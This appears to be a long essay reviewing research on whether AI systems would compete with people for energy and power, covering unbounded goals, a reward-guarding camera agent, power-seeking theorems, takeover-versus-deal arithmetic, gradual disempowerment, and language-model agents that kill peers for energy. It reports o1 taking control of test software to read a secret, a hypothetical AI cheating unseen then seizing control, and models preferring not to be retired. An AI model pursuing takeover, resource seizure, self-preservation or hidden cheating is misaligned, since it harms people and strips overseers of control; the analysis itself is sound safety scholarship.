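Data centres and households already compete for electricity. World electricity demand rose by 3% in 2025, faster than total energy supply, and the Energy Institute names data centres and AI among the new sources of demand, along with electric vehicles. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as the bodies of ten million people. Chipmaking also uses electricity. Kolasi, in an essay on AI's energy use, notes that the chipmaker TSMC consumes roughly 10% of Taiwan's supply, though not all its chips are for AI.

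In the United States, this competition has become a political issue. McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, describes elections in Virginia that depended on which candidate would be toughest on data centres. A state senator there said many people would vote on this issue alone, even if it meant splitting their vote between parties.

McKibben says household electricity rates are starting to soar, and blames the Trump administration for encouraging data centres while shutting down cheap solar and wind power. Fuel prices probably also contributed, since the Energy Institute reports that US gas prices rose by 50% in 2025. A higher bill therefore doesn't show by itself how much data centres added to it.

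A grid can deliver only so much electricity at a time, so power used by one customer is unavailable to others. When a new data centre connects to a grid that is already short of power, other customers may have to pay more or use less. Over several years, companies can build more power stations, and both data centres and other customers can have more. Solar generation grew by about 30% in 2025, although the Energy Institute's review also warns that grids and storage are not keeping up with new generation. The world's total energy use equals only about one part in 9,200 of the sunlight reaching Earth, but people are already fighting over electricity because they can't build power stations and cables fast enough.

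People and companies are acquiring the power here. Technology companies build data centres because they expect customers to pay for the computing, and the AI systems inside don't own the electricity or bid for it. Households can respond as they would to any other large industry, by voting for candidates who promise to restrain it.

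## Goal structure: which aims need resources without limit

An AI with goals of its own might keep finding uses for more energy, as technology companies do, or it might eventually have enough. Scarcity causes conflict only if demand keeps growing, so the AI's goals matter more than how much energy the Sun supplies.

A goal is unbounded if more resources would always help achieve it a little better, over any distance and any length of time. Making as many paperclips as possible, anywhere and forever, is unbounded, while keeping one office supplied with paperclips until December is bounded.

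### Goals that always have a use for more

Limiting a goal to one place may not limit the demand for resources. Bostrom points out that an AI that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the universe. It could build computers there to find better ways of running the planet, and defences to protect it. If space travel took few enough resources, even a tiny improvement would justify it.

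Limiting how much an AI aims to produce may not limit the resources it can use. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It makes them but can't be certain it counted correctly, so it keeps checking. Suppose it starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance that it made a mistake, and each check (with any repair) makes that chance ten times smaller. The first check adds 0.0009 to its probability of success and the next adds 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the AI always has a use for more checking equipment.

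Bostrom's conclusion holds only if checking harms nothing the AI cares about. If each check carried a one-in-a-million risk of wrecking the paperclips, perhaps because people might retaliate against an AI that kept taking their equipment, the AI would stop after three checks. A fourth would add only 0.0000009 to its chance of success, which is less than the 0.000001 risk.

A deadline can also end an AI's need for more resources. Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would just delay the milk, but after delivering it, the AI could go on confirming the delivery forever. If its goal were to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it did after those ten minutes could change whether it had succeeded.

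Real AI systems will probably want more than one thing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that this makes endless demand for resources more likely. People stop wanting oxygen once they can breathe, but many of them would go on improving the world for as long as it was easy. An AI with thousands of preferences would always have a use for more resources if it could never fully satisfy one of them, or if it wanted to defend one thing until the end of time. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could use extra energy to become more certain that it was red and to stop anyone from repainting it.

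This is a good argument that such an AI would always have some use for spare resources, but a weaker one that it would take them from people, because its other preferences might count against it. If a little more certainty about the car were worth a billionth of a unit to the AI, and leaving people alone were worth a thousandth, it would leave them alone.

### An agent that guards its reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne analysed a related case in a 2022 paper on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in ways that bring it reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates their argument with an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile.

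1. To collect as much reward as possible, a very capable agent has to work out what causes the reward.
2. It considers the possibility that the cause is the state of its camera, and not whether anyone is happy.
3. It tests this by gluing a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, and the reward keeps coming.
4. From then on, it wants to make sure that nothing ever interferes with the photograph. People might remove it, so the agent has a reason to get rid of them. A comet might strike the camera, so it has a reason to build a shield.

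Cohen observes that the agent can always use more energy to protect its sensors slightly better. The three researchers conclude that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them too little to grow food.

The photograph itself requires almost no resources. The agent needs energy because it cares about reward in the distant future, and an agent that wanted only a high score on its present task would have no use for a comet shield. The argument also assumes that the agent pursues reward itself, but Turner doubts that training with rewards reliably produces such an agent.

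### One choice, three agents

Even an AI that always wants more may not be willing to fight for it. Suppose an AI can either accept a deal that guarantees it 40% of all resources or attempt a takeover that has a 60% chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The table shows how much three agents value each option, on a scale where having everything is worth 1.

| What the agent values | Deal | Takeover attempt | Choice |
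|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of resources (linear utility) | 0.40 | 0.60 | Takeover |
| The square root of its share | 0.63 | 0.60 | Deal |
| Having at least 1% | 1 | 0.60 | Deal |

The square-root agent always wants more resources, but it takes the deal because it is risk-averse. Each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before, so the resources it might win matter less to it than those it might lose.

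How much protection this gives people depends on the odds. The next table shows the smallest certain share that each agent would accept instead of attempting a takeover.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Linear | Square root | Satisfied with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 1% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 1% |

In a deal with the square-root agent, people could keep up to 64% of resources if its chance of winning is 60%, but only about 2% if its chance is 99%. Risk aversion therefore helps most while AI systems are still unsure of winning.

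The agent that is satisfied with 1% of resources will accept a deal that gives it the full 1%, whatever its odds of winning a conflict. If people offered it only half of that, which is worth nothing to it, any chance of success would give it a reason to attack. Even 1% could be enormous, since 1% of the Sun's output is about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI that was easy to satisfy could be dangerous if it feared that people would build a rival, or if it used up Earth simply because it started there.

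Capping an agent's utility makes it less willing to take risks, but it may still want more resources. Suppose an agent values x units of resources at x / (x + 1), which approaches but never reaches 1. With a million units, it is within a millionth of the maximum. It would still take a second million if doing so had no downside, but it wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything to get them.

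### When an agent strips a region it doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models what an agent with a use for more resources would do to places it has no interest in. The model's universe is divided into separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each, which may change the region, use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total.

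A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about an agent that has a cheap lunch available in some region and can carry it out alongside its other plans.

- If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best plans produces resources there.
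- If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all its best plans produce resources there.
- The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, provided it doesn't care too much. The condition is V > u + Δu, where V is the value the agent can achieve elsewhere with the region's resources, u is the most it can achieve elsewhere without them, and Δu is the largest difference that the state of the region could make to it.

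For example, suppose an agent can get a utility of 100 from other regions without the resources of the region where people live, and 103 with them. If what happens to the inhabited region can change the agent's utility by at most 2, the agent will use that region's resources. If it can change the agent's utility by 5, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will use them.

Producing resources in a region can be a very small intrusion, since a single solar panel on a roof would count. To show an agent taking nearly everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or permanently disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which disorders it and releases one unit of energy. It can spend that energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It aims to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

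Suppose people live in a region containing the bits 1010, the only other region contains 0000, and an agent cares only about getting 1s in that other region. If it leaves people alone, it has to burn two of the four 0s there to turn the remaining two into 1s. If it burns all four of the people's bits instead, it can turn all four 0s into 1s, so it burns everything people have.

The result depends on how much the agent still wants. If the other region were 1110, the agent would need to burn only one of the people's bits to change the last 0 to a 1, and would have no use for the rest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ensure that the agent has a use for all of the people's bits by assuming that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the human region has bits.

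An agent that cares about the human region won't necessarily give people what they want. If a 1 there were worth twice as much to the agent as a 1 elsewhere, it would burn bits in the other region to turn 1010 in the human region into 1111, and people who liked the original pattern would lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent plans perfectly and stands outside the world it acts on. The model can include other agents only if the agent can already predict their responses. Each region also develops separately, so people can retaliate against what the agent has built elsewhere only by reducing the resources it has to spend. These assumptions make taking resources look safer than it might be.

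### Objections to the model

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and finds this unsurprising. Thorstad likewise grinds up coffee beans every morning without caring about their welfare. But the argument for catastrophe is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people to some extent.

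The theorem with Δu shows only that these agents would sometimes take resources from the human region to benefit other places. Most decision-makers sometimes move resources between places, and often they should. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show that these agents are likely to take enough to disempower people permanently.

Thorstad also notes that the designers of the agent in the Bit Universe could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. This would prevent the burning, but 1010 would still become 1111.

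Thorstad also suggests having an agent estimate γ, the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the value of the act by γ or γ². Suppose seizing a continent is worth 1,000 to an agent and has a γ of 0.02, while a modest project is worth 10 and has a γ of 0.99. Multiplying by γ gives 20 against 9.9, so the agent still seizes the continent. Multiplying by γ² gives 0.4 against 9.8, so it chooses the project. But if the continent were worth 100,000, the agent would seize it even with γ². In Thorstad's other version, the agent ignores any act with a γ below some threshold, however much the act is worth.

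A threshold of this kind limits how an agent may pursue its goal, even when the goal is unbounded. The hard part is getting a real system to follow the rule and estimate γ honestly. Thorstad thinks anyone who considers this too hard has to argue for that view. People who expect it to work also need an argument, because developers can't set a trained system's goals as easily as they can set the weights in a toy model.

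### Whether growth makes sharing more attractive

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the prospect of enormous growth gives rivals less reason to fight over shares. An essay with the same title in Drexler's newsletter, AI Prospects, describes two parties who could divide a thousand times the resources they have today. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, meaning each doubling of resources is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million.

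The table shows how many doublings one party would gain or lose by ending up with different shares of everything, if each party has half now.

| Total resources | 10% share | 50% share | 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | −2.3 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 50% more | −1.7 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 1,000 times as much | +7.6 | +10.0 | +10.8 |

Without growth, a party can gain only at the other's expense. But if total resources grow a thousandfold, a party whose share falls from half to 10% is still 200 times as rich as it is now, and a party that takes 90% instead of half adds little to what it could have had by agreement. Drexler adds that greed is risky, because trying to take nearly everything would provoke a conflict in which both might lose the gains.

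The argument depends on that risk. On logarithmic utility alone, growth doesn't make a larger share any less attractive, because the gap between a half share and a 90% share is 0.8 doublings in every row. If a failed grab leaves the greedy party with 10% of the total, that party needs a 73% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile, with or without growth. If failure destroys the growth and leaves the party where it is today, it needs a 92% chance.

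Drexler recognises that the logarithmic formula doesn't fully capture the point, and appeals to how people see such choices in advance. Most people would be much keener to double their present income than to double a windfall that had already changed their lives. The argument works only if people can see the whole increase coming and decide on it once. If growth arrived in small steps, they might quarrel over each one.

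An AI with linear utility would not find sharing more attractive as total resources grew. It would give up a guaranteed half for a chance at 90% whenever its odds were above about 56%, even if the total were a thousand times larger. Drexler also excludes some human motives. Growth can't give everyone higher status than everyone else, and Drexler calls the desire for power over others "problematic" even in a world of plenty.

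### Whether developers will build AI that goes hard

Much therefore depends on which goals AI systems will have. Yudkowsky expects at least some superintelligences to "go hard", meaning they will pursue their aims tenaciously and use all the energy they can get. One reason is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, it would count that AI as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or another company would continue. The most profitable AI is one that can solve hard problems, such as curing cancer, and Yudkowsky doubts that an easygoing AI could do that.

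Yudkowsky's example of going hard is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and read a secret text, but the program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network and found that it could control the software that ran the test programs. It then started a new copy of the broken program with an instruction to print the secret. Nobody had trained o1 specifically to do this, but OpenAI had rewarded chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught the model to notice errors and try other approaches.

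This is evidence of persistence, which an AI can have without having an unbounded goal. o1 needed only the secret text to complete its task. Stockfish, a chess program that Yudkowsky also mentions, fights for every pawn but never tries to get more electricity, because its search covers only chess positions. A company can sell an AI that works tenaciously on limited tasks, but it would have to replace one that hoarded computers instead of finishing a customer's work. Profit therefore selects against laziness and visible overreach, though overreach that the company didn't notice could survive.

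Yudkowsky has two further arguments, which don't depend on profit:

- **Limits add complexity.** A goal that covers everything an AI knows about is simpler than one with extra machinery to restrict it in space, time and effort. If training produces a jumble of a hundred goals, at least one will probably lack such limits.
- **Modest agents may build immodest ones.** A lazy person who could make tireless genies might find that the laziest option. Similarly, an AI content with a good enough result might build an AI that maximises, because that would also bring a good enough result.

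The reply to the argument from complexity is that training may limit a system's goals without a separate mechanism for doing so. A system rewarded for tasks that end within hours may acquire goals that concern only those tasks. This seems less likely for systems trained on projects lasting months.

The argument about genies applies to "satisficing", an idea that Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956. A satisficer carries out any plan that is good enough. Building a maximiser might qualify, but so might many harmless plans, and a satisficer has no reason to favour or avoid building the maximiser. Designers would need to add a rule against building maximisers, or make the satisficer's goals cover what a maximiser would do.

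Many people seem content with little, but Carlsmith's example of a billion-dollar cheque suggests that this is partly because gaining more takes effort. Yudkowsky adds that people who have never been able to reshape distant galaxies have had no reason to form a view about them, but might find they have one if they could.

### What trained models seem to want

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) divides the unintended preferences of AI systems by whether developers could satisfy them without giving up much. Developers could easily satisfy an AI that wanted a high score on each task, because they could give it the score without changing the model they deploy. They would have to give up a lot to satisfy an AI that wanted to influence its successors or events far in the future.

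Redwood Research reports signs that existing models seek high scores or similar success in training. It also notes that some models may prefer not to be retired, or would like to keep a public voice through a blog. These wishes extend beyond a single task but take very few resources to satisfy. For example, a company can store a model on a few disks. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, however, an AI that wanted to be as certain as possible of its own preservation could use a galaxy's worth of defences, so we can't tell how many resources would satisfy an AI just from knowing that it wants to be preserved.

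The essay includes a small test on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The researcher gave it a draft and offered it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on whatever cheap thing it most wanted. The model generally denied having preferences. In one of two runs, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with $5 more if it completed its task. In the other, it refused both options. Two runs can't establish much, and the model may have denied having preferences because it thought they were unwelcome, as a summary of its reasoning suggested.

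Preferences that take few resources to satisfy can still lead to a takeover if developers leave them unsatisfied. Redwood Research discusses a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an AI called Alex wants things such as reward and approval. Developers catch Alex cheating and penalise it, which teaches it to cheat only where they can't see. Once Alex is strong enough, it seizes control to secure its reward.

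The proposed remedy is to give an AI nearly all, say 99%, of the things it wants that take few resources to provide, for as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers. If the AI were 90% sure that this would continue, cooperation would be worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, of the most it could hope for. It would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above about 89%. If it expected cooperation to get it only 30% of what it wanted, a chance slightly above 30% would be enough.

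Redwood Research doesn't expect that granting an AI the wishes that take few resources to satisfy would restrain it if it were vastly more powerful than humanity, and doing so could backfire with an AI that has mixed motives. If nine-tenths of an AI's motivation came from such wishes and one-tenth from a desire for lasting power, granting the wishes would leave the desire for power to direct most of what it did. The AI would still be more afraid of getting caught than one that had wanted only power from the start, because it could lose what it was being given.

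## Influence over outcomes: growing richer while losing control

AIs could come to decide most of what happens without ever taking anything from anyone. This is the defenders' second reply to critics who say that trade makes both sides richer. Shares of influence always add up to one, so any rise in AI's share lowers humanity's, even if both sides grow richer.

Suppose people own 100 units of wealth that grow by 3% a year, and AIs control 1 unit that grows by 30% a year. Neither side takes anything from the other.

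| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 134 | 14 | 91% |
| 20 | 181 | 190 | 49% |
| 30 | 243 | 2,620 | 8% |
| 40 | 326 | 36,119 | 0.9% |

The two are about equal after 20 years. After 40, people are more than three times as rich as they were at the start but hold less than 1% of the total. Their share barely changes in the first ten years, and most of it disappears in the next twenty.

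All of this comes from the gap between the growth rates. If AI wealth grew by 4% a year, it would need almost 480 years to catch up. If people earned the same return as the AIs, they would keep 99% of the wealth forever. So defenders have to explain why people, who start out owning nearly everything, wouldn't invest in whatever grows fastest.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) assumes peace and the rule of law, and explains how people could still lose control as they grow richer. It compares people to the landowning aristocracy, which held most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution and lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. Most of the growth went to new firms in new industries, and landowners had trouble buying into them. People would have the same trouble investing in AI-run firms, and would know much less about those firms than the AIs managing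 them.

AIs that could own property would also keep some of the value they created. If 1% of the human share passed to AIs in each round of growth, people would have half of the total after 69 rounds. According to a guess in the essay, existing owners usually capture less than half of the value in a growing economy. If they kept exactly half of their share in each round, it would fall below 1% after seven rounds.

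This arithmetic assumes that no wealth flows back to people. If a tax returned 1% of AI wealth to people in each round, a 1% leak would lower the human share until it levelled off at half. With a 10% tax, it would level off at about 91%. People can therefore keep a large share of a fast-growing economy without being good investors, as long as they can still tax it.

### When a smaller share matters

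A smaller share of wealth hurts people most when they want the same things as AIs and the richer side gets more of them. Suppose both sides spend the same fraction of their wealth on a fixed supply of farmland. People would then hold 99% of the land at the start and 0.9% after 40 years. They could buy three times as many factory-made goods as at the start, but would hold less than a hundredth as much land.

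Majority rule can turn a gradual decline in people's share of wealth into a sudden loss of control. If votes were proportional to wealth and the AIs voted together, people would win every vote against them until about year 20 and lose every vote after that. If the AIs instead split into two rival groups with 49% of the votes each, and people had the other 2%, any two of the three could form a majority, so the human votes would count for as much as either group's. Wealth also matters where force decides the outcome, because it buys weapons and defences.

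Rights, vetoes and separate domains can protect people with a very small share. A patient can refuse an operation without majority support. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution even if the other fourteen members want it. But a veto only lets its holder stop things, and all these protections need someone to enforce them. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that a property right is often just a row in a database, backed by a state with the means and the will to use force. If AIs came to control the state, they would also control whether these protections were enforced.

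A shrinking share of wealth might even make people safer. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), whose writer had earlier made the comparison with aristocrats, argues that AIs would have less reason to band together against human owners whose property had become insignificant. In the wealth example, seizing everything people own would increase AI wealth by 95% in year 20 but by only 0.9% in year 40, which the AIs could gain in less than two weeks of ordinary growth.

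AIs may be less tempted to seize human property as it shrinks as a share of all wealth, but seizing it would probably also become easier. A small share of all wealth could still include a large share of something scarce, such as land on Earth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, warn that two economies on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that capable AIs might then stop respecting human property.

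### Earth for humans, the galaxy for AI

Bales describes a case in which people keep a domain of their own. Humanity controls most of Earth's resources, while AIs control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. This could happen if the AIs cared slightly about people, or if people had very destructive weapons that would survive a first strike, so that seizing Earth wasn't worth the risk of retaliation.

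Bales considers humanity largely disenfranchised in this case, because people have no say in most of what civilisation does. The opposing view is that people who can still build a flourishing civilisation haven't lost power in any meaningful sense. They might live longer and be able to do far more than anyone can today.

Bales leaves the choice between these views partly open, because whether to call the outcome "disempowerment" depends partly on whether it is bad. The AIs might build something morally worthwhile in the galaxy, or they might fill it with paperclips. Morality might also require using as many resources as possible for good ends, in which case a flourishing Earth would do little to make up for a wasted galaxy. If the AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence once they existed, but it wouldn't follow that people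 should create them.

Bales defines disenfranchisement as losing influence that humanity would otherwise have had, so the size of the loss also depends on the baseline. People have no influence over distant stars today. If AIs settle the rest of the galaxy, someone who expected human descendants to settle it will see an enormous loss, while someone who thinks humans would never have left the Solar System can say that they lose nothing.

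### Gradual disempowerment

On Earth, people and AIs would probably share the same economies and governments. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of both without any AI seizing power or planning to. They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these systems needed human participation to thrive. If AIs can do nearly everything better or more cheaply, this reason to serve people disappears.

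Companies would replace workers with AI, and then the people who make decisions. Workers would lose their wages, and with them much of their say over what the economy produces.

In culture, AIs would produce more of the art and ideas people encounter and become companions to many people. Until now, a group whose beliefs ruined its members' health or ability to work has tended to lose out to other groups. If machines did the work, a culture that was bad for people could still spread and prosper.

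Governments now depend on taxes from human work. A government that depended instead on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and AI would give it new ways to influence what they thought.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Workers who lose their jobs might ask the government to restrict AI. But the companies that replaced them with AI have grown richer and can spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the companies win, they replace more workers and have still more to spend. An organisation that keeps humans in charge out of principle risks losing to competitors that don't.

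This argument doesn't need Carlsmith's fourth premise, that AIs will seek power in unintended ways, because it applies even if every AI does what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with its developer's intentions isn't enough. They add that human extinction is plausible, since human flourishing takes substantial resources and the loss of influence would be worldwide and permanent.

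*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) supports the point about governments by comparing them with states funded by oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't depend on their work. In fact, most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are not poor. Saudi Arabia is still a useful example, because its government has spent oil money on its citizens for decades while giving them very little say.

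The paper proposes taxing the use of AI models soon, while governments still have a reason to listen to voters. The tax could support people who have lost their wages. But it would also make governments more dependent on AI revenue, which the paper warns about, so it would need to come with some other protection for citizens' influence.

### Whether all humans would lose control

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may lose their wages but doubts that humanity would lose control. People own the capital by default, and it would still earn income. If AIs earned wages, companies could quickly build more computers to run more AIs, and competition among them might push their wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50%. On this view, economic power would end up with a small number of humans.

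The post makes a similar point about the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, so it is hard to see why all of them would let that happen. The post's guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

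This is a strong objection to the claim that every human would lose power, but rule by a few dozen humans would still leave billions without a say. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, likewise predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone, so the first winners would be other people.

The point about capital also assumes that AIs don't own much of it. Growiec and colleagues consider what happens if they do. A human economy and an AI economy grow side by side, and the human share of capital gradually falls towards zero, even if AIs respect human property. AI-owned capital affects people's incomes the way foreign-owned capital does, because the profits go elsewhere. Inequality among people might fall at the same time.

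In this scenario, people run their capital with human workers, helped at most by AI tools. If people let AIs run that capital, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects, it might grow as fast as the AIs' own. Growiec and colleagues also leave saving and preferences largely unspecified, so they don't prove that the human share will vanish, though they expect it to.

But people could lose their influence in another way if they let AIs run everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions without losing power, because they can still change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. They are permanently disempowered if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back, even if they keep their formal authority. Shareholders who could neither understand nor replace their AI managers might own 99% of all wealth but control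 almost none of it. People's share of wealth can therefore overstate their influence as well as understate it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that handing decisions to well-aligned AIs could increase people's control, because the AIs would be better than people at getting what people want. This is plausible as long as the AIs stay aligned. If they became misaligned, people who could no longer take back control of the decisions would have no remedy.

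Culture raises a similar problem. The same post argues that people with money would still decide which culture sells. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who did well. But *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* compares people dealing with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old with parents. Parents can change what a child wants, often just by pointing out consequences or offering something new. If AIs could do this to adults, people's purchases would no longer be an independent check on what AIs produced. The essay suggests people might need legal protection from some kinds of influence, as children do now.

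### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies contain movements, conflicts and governments that react to what they expect to happen, so the process might branch, stop or reverse. People may also react before advanced AI arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

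The Virginia elections in which data centres were the deciding issue are a small example of such a reaction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes from the slow pace that people can understand the problem better and respond to it as it develops. The wealth example suggests a limit to this. After ten years people still hold 91% of the wealth, so the danger is easy to dismiss, but twenty years later they hold 8%. Resistance has to come while governments still need voters and companies still need workers.

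The post then describes a version of the scenario that its writer finds more convincing than expected. About 20 companies build leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. People prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Those who object start fewer AI companies, so they own less and less of the economy. The opposition loses because the people who care most about keeping control gain the least from giving it up.

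### Whether ordinary people would notice the loss

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* questions whether the loss would matter to most people. An ordinary person today has almost no effect on the economy, elections or which technologies get built, and is still reasonably happy. Replacing distant bankers and officials with AIs might make little difference to such a person. The essay also makes a version of the abundance argument, noting that even a billionth of the galaxies in the observable universe would be at least 200 galaxies.

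According to the essay, this hope could still fail. A single dominant AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to leave them anything, and intense competition among many AIs could gradually eliminate whatever the AIs had left for people.

The comparison with an ordinary voter also overlooks voters' collective power. One vote among 100 million almost never decides an election, but together those voters can remove a government. Politicians have to take this into account, which benefits each of them every day. If human votes stopped mattering, each voter would lose almost no individual influence but would lose the protection that their collective power provides.

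Barnett goes further in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), the forum post that announced the paper. Barnett argues that aristocrats lost relative power in the Industrial Revolution without necessarily becoming worse off, and that most other people gained. AIs might also have interests that deserve moral weight, in which case their rise could be good overall. Barnett adds that each person is already helpless against everyone else combined and relies on the law for protection.

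Other readers asked how such laws could bind superintelligent AIs, since chimpanzees could never have used law to keep humans out of their forests. One also asked whether AIs wouldn't eventually own all the capital if they managed it better than people. Barnett's comparison with aristocrats is a good reason not to treat a falling share as a harm in itself. It is less reassuring about law, because other humans made and enforced the laws that protected aristocrats.

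### Whether influence is a fixed quantity

Critics can also argue that the total amount of influence can grow, because inventions create new things to decide. For example, nobody could influence air routes before aeroplanes were invented.

Suppose people make 100 decisions, and AIs then create 9,900 new ones about mining asteroids and make all of them. The human share falls to 1%, but people still decide everything they decided before. Suppose instead that inventions create 100 new decisions, which people make, while AIs take over 50 of the old ones, including who gets water. People now make 150 decisions out of 200. Their share is 75%, but they have lost control of something they had, which did not happen in the first case.

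The first case assumes that activity on the asteroids does not affect Earth. If the mines supplied an AI economy whose waste heat warmed Earth, people would still make their 100 decisions but would get worse results from them.

People and AIs may also want different things. Suppose one decision is about Earth and another is about Jupiter. Humanity values getting its way at 9 on Earth and 1 on Jupiter, while the AIs value getting their way at 1 on Earth and 9 on Jupiter. If a coin toss settles each decision, each side gets 5 on average. If people decide about Earth and AIs decide about Jupiter, each side gets 9. Each side has half the influence in both cases, but both do much better when they divide the decisions by what they care about.

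The critics are therefore right that a fixed total of shares doesn't make the outcome zero-sum. But the division has to last. AIs strong enough to decide both questions alone could do so and get 10 instead of 9, leaving people with nothing. They would keep to the division only if breaking it caused them a loss greater than that gain of 1.

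## Experiments: language-model agents that can trade, share or seize

Researchers can now watch on a small scale what AI systems do when they could gain by breaking a peaceful division. They use language-model agents, which are programs that repeatedly describe a situation to a language model, have it choose an action, and carry out that action. Unlike the agents in the gridworld simulations, these agents get no training for the particular game. They act on habits learned from human writing and from their developers' training.

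### With and without food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of competition for food. The agents lose energy at every step and die when they run out. They can collect food, give energy to others, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions describe these actions but set no goal.

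In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each, and there is no food. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps, or about 40 if it immediately kills the other. Sharing can't create more energy, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack after the words "simulation game" |
|---|---|---|---|
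| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but every figure is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per cell. One attacker wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

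Five of the eight models never attacked the other agent for energy, even though the instructions mentioned no risk or penalty. Most of those five didn't share either, and in many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are larger than the "mini" models and were just as peaceful.

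When food kept growing back and up to 60 agents lived on the grid, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. This suggests that scarcity made it more violent, but the two tests also differed in number of agents, starting energy and length, so scarcity may not explain the whole change.

Scarcity had less effect where agents could earn the resources they needed to keep running. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small open models earned energy by answering exam questions and used energy for every piece of text they produced. An agent that ran out shut down until another agent donated some. Agents that correctly answered the same question split the reward. Each condition had five runs of 30 rounds.

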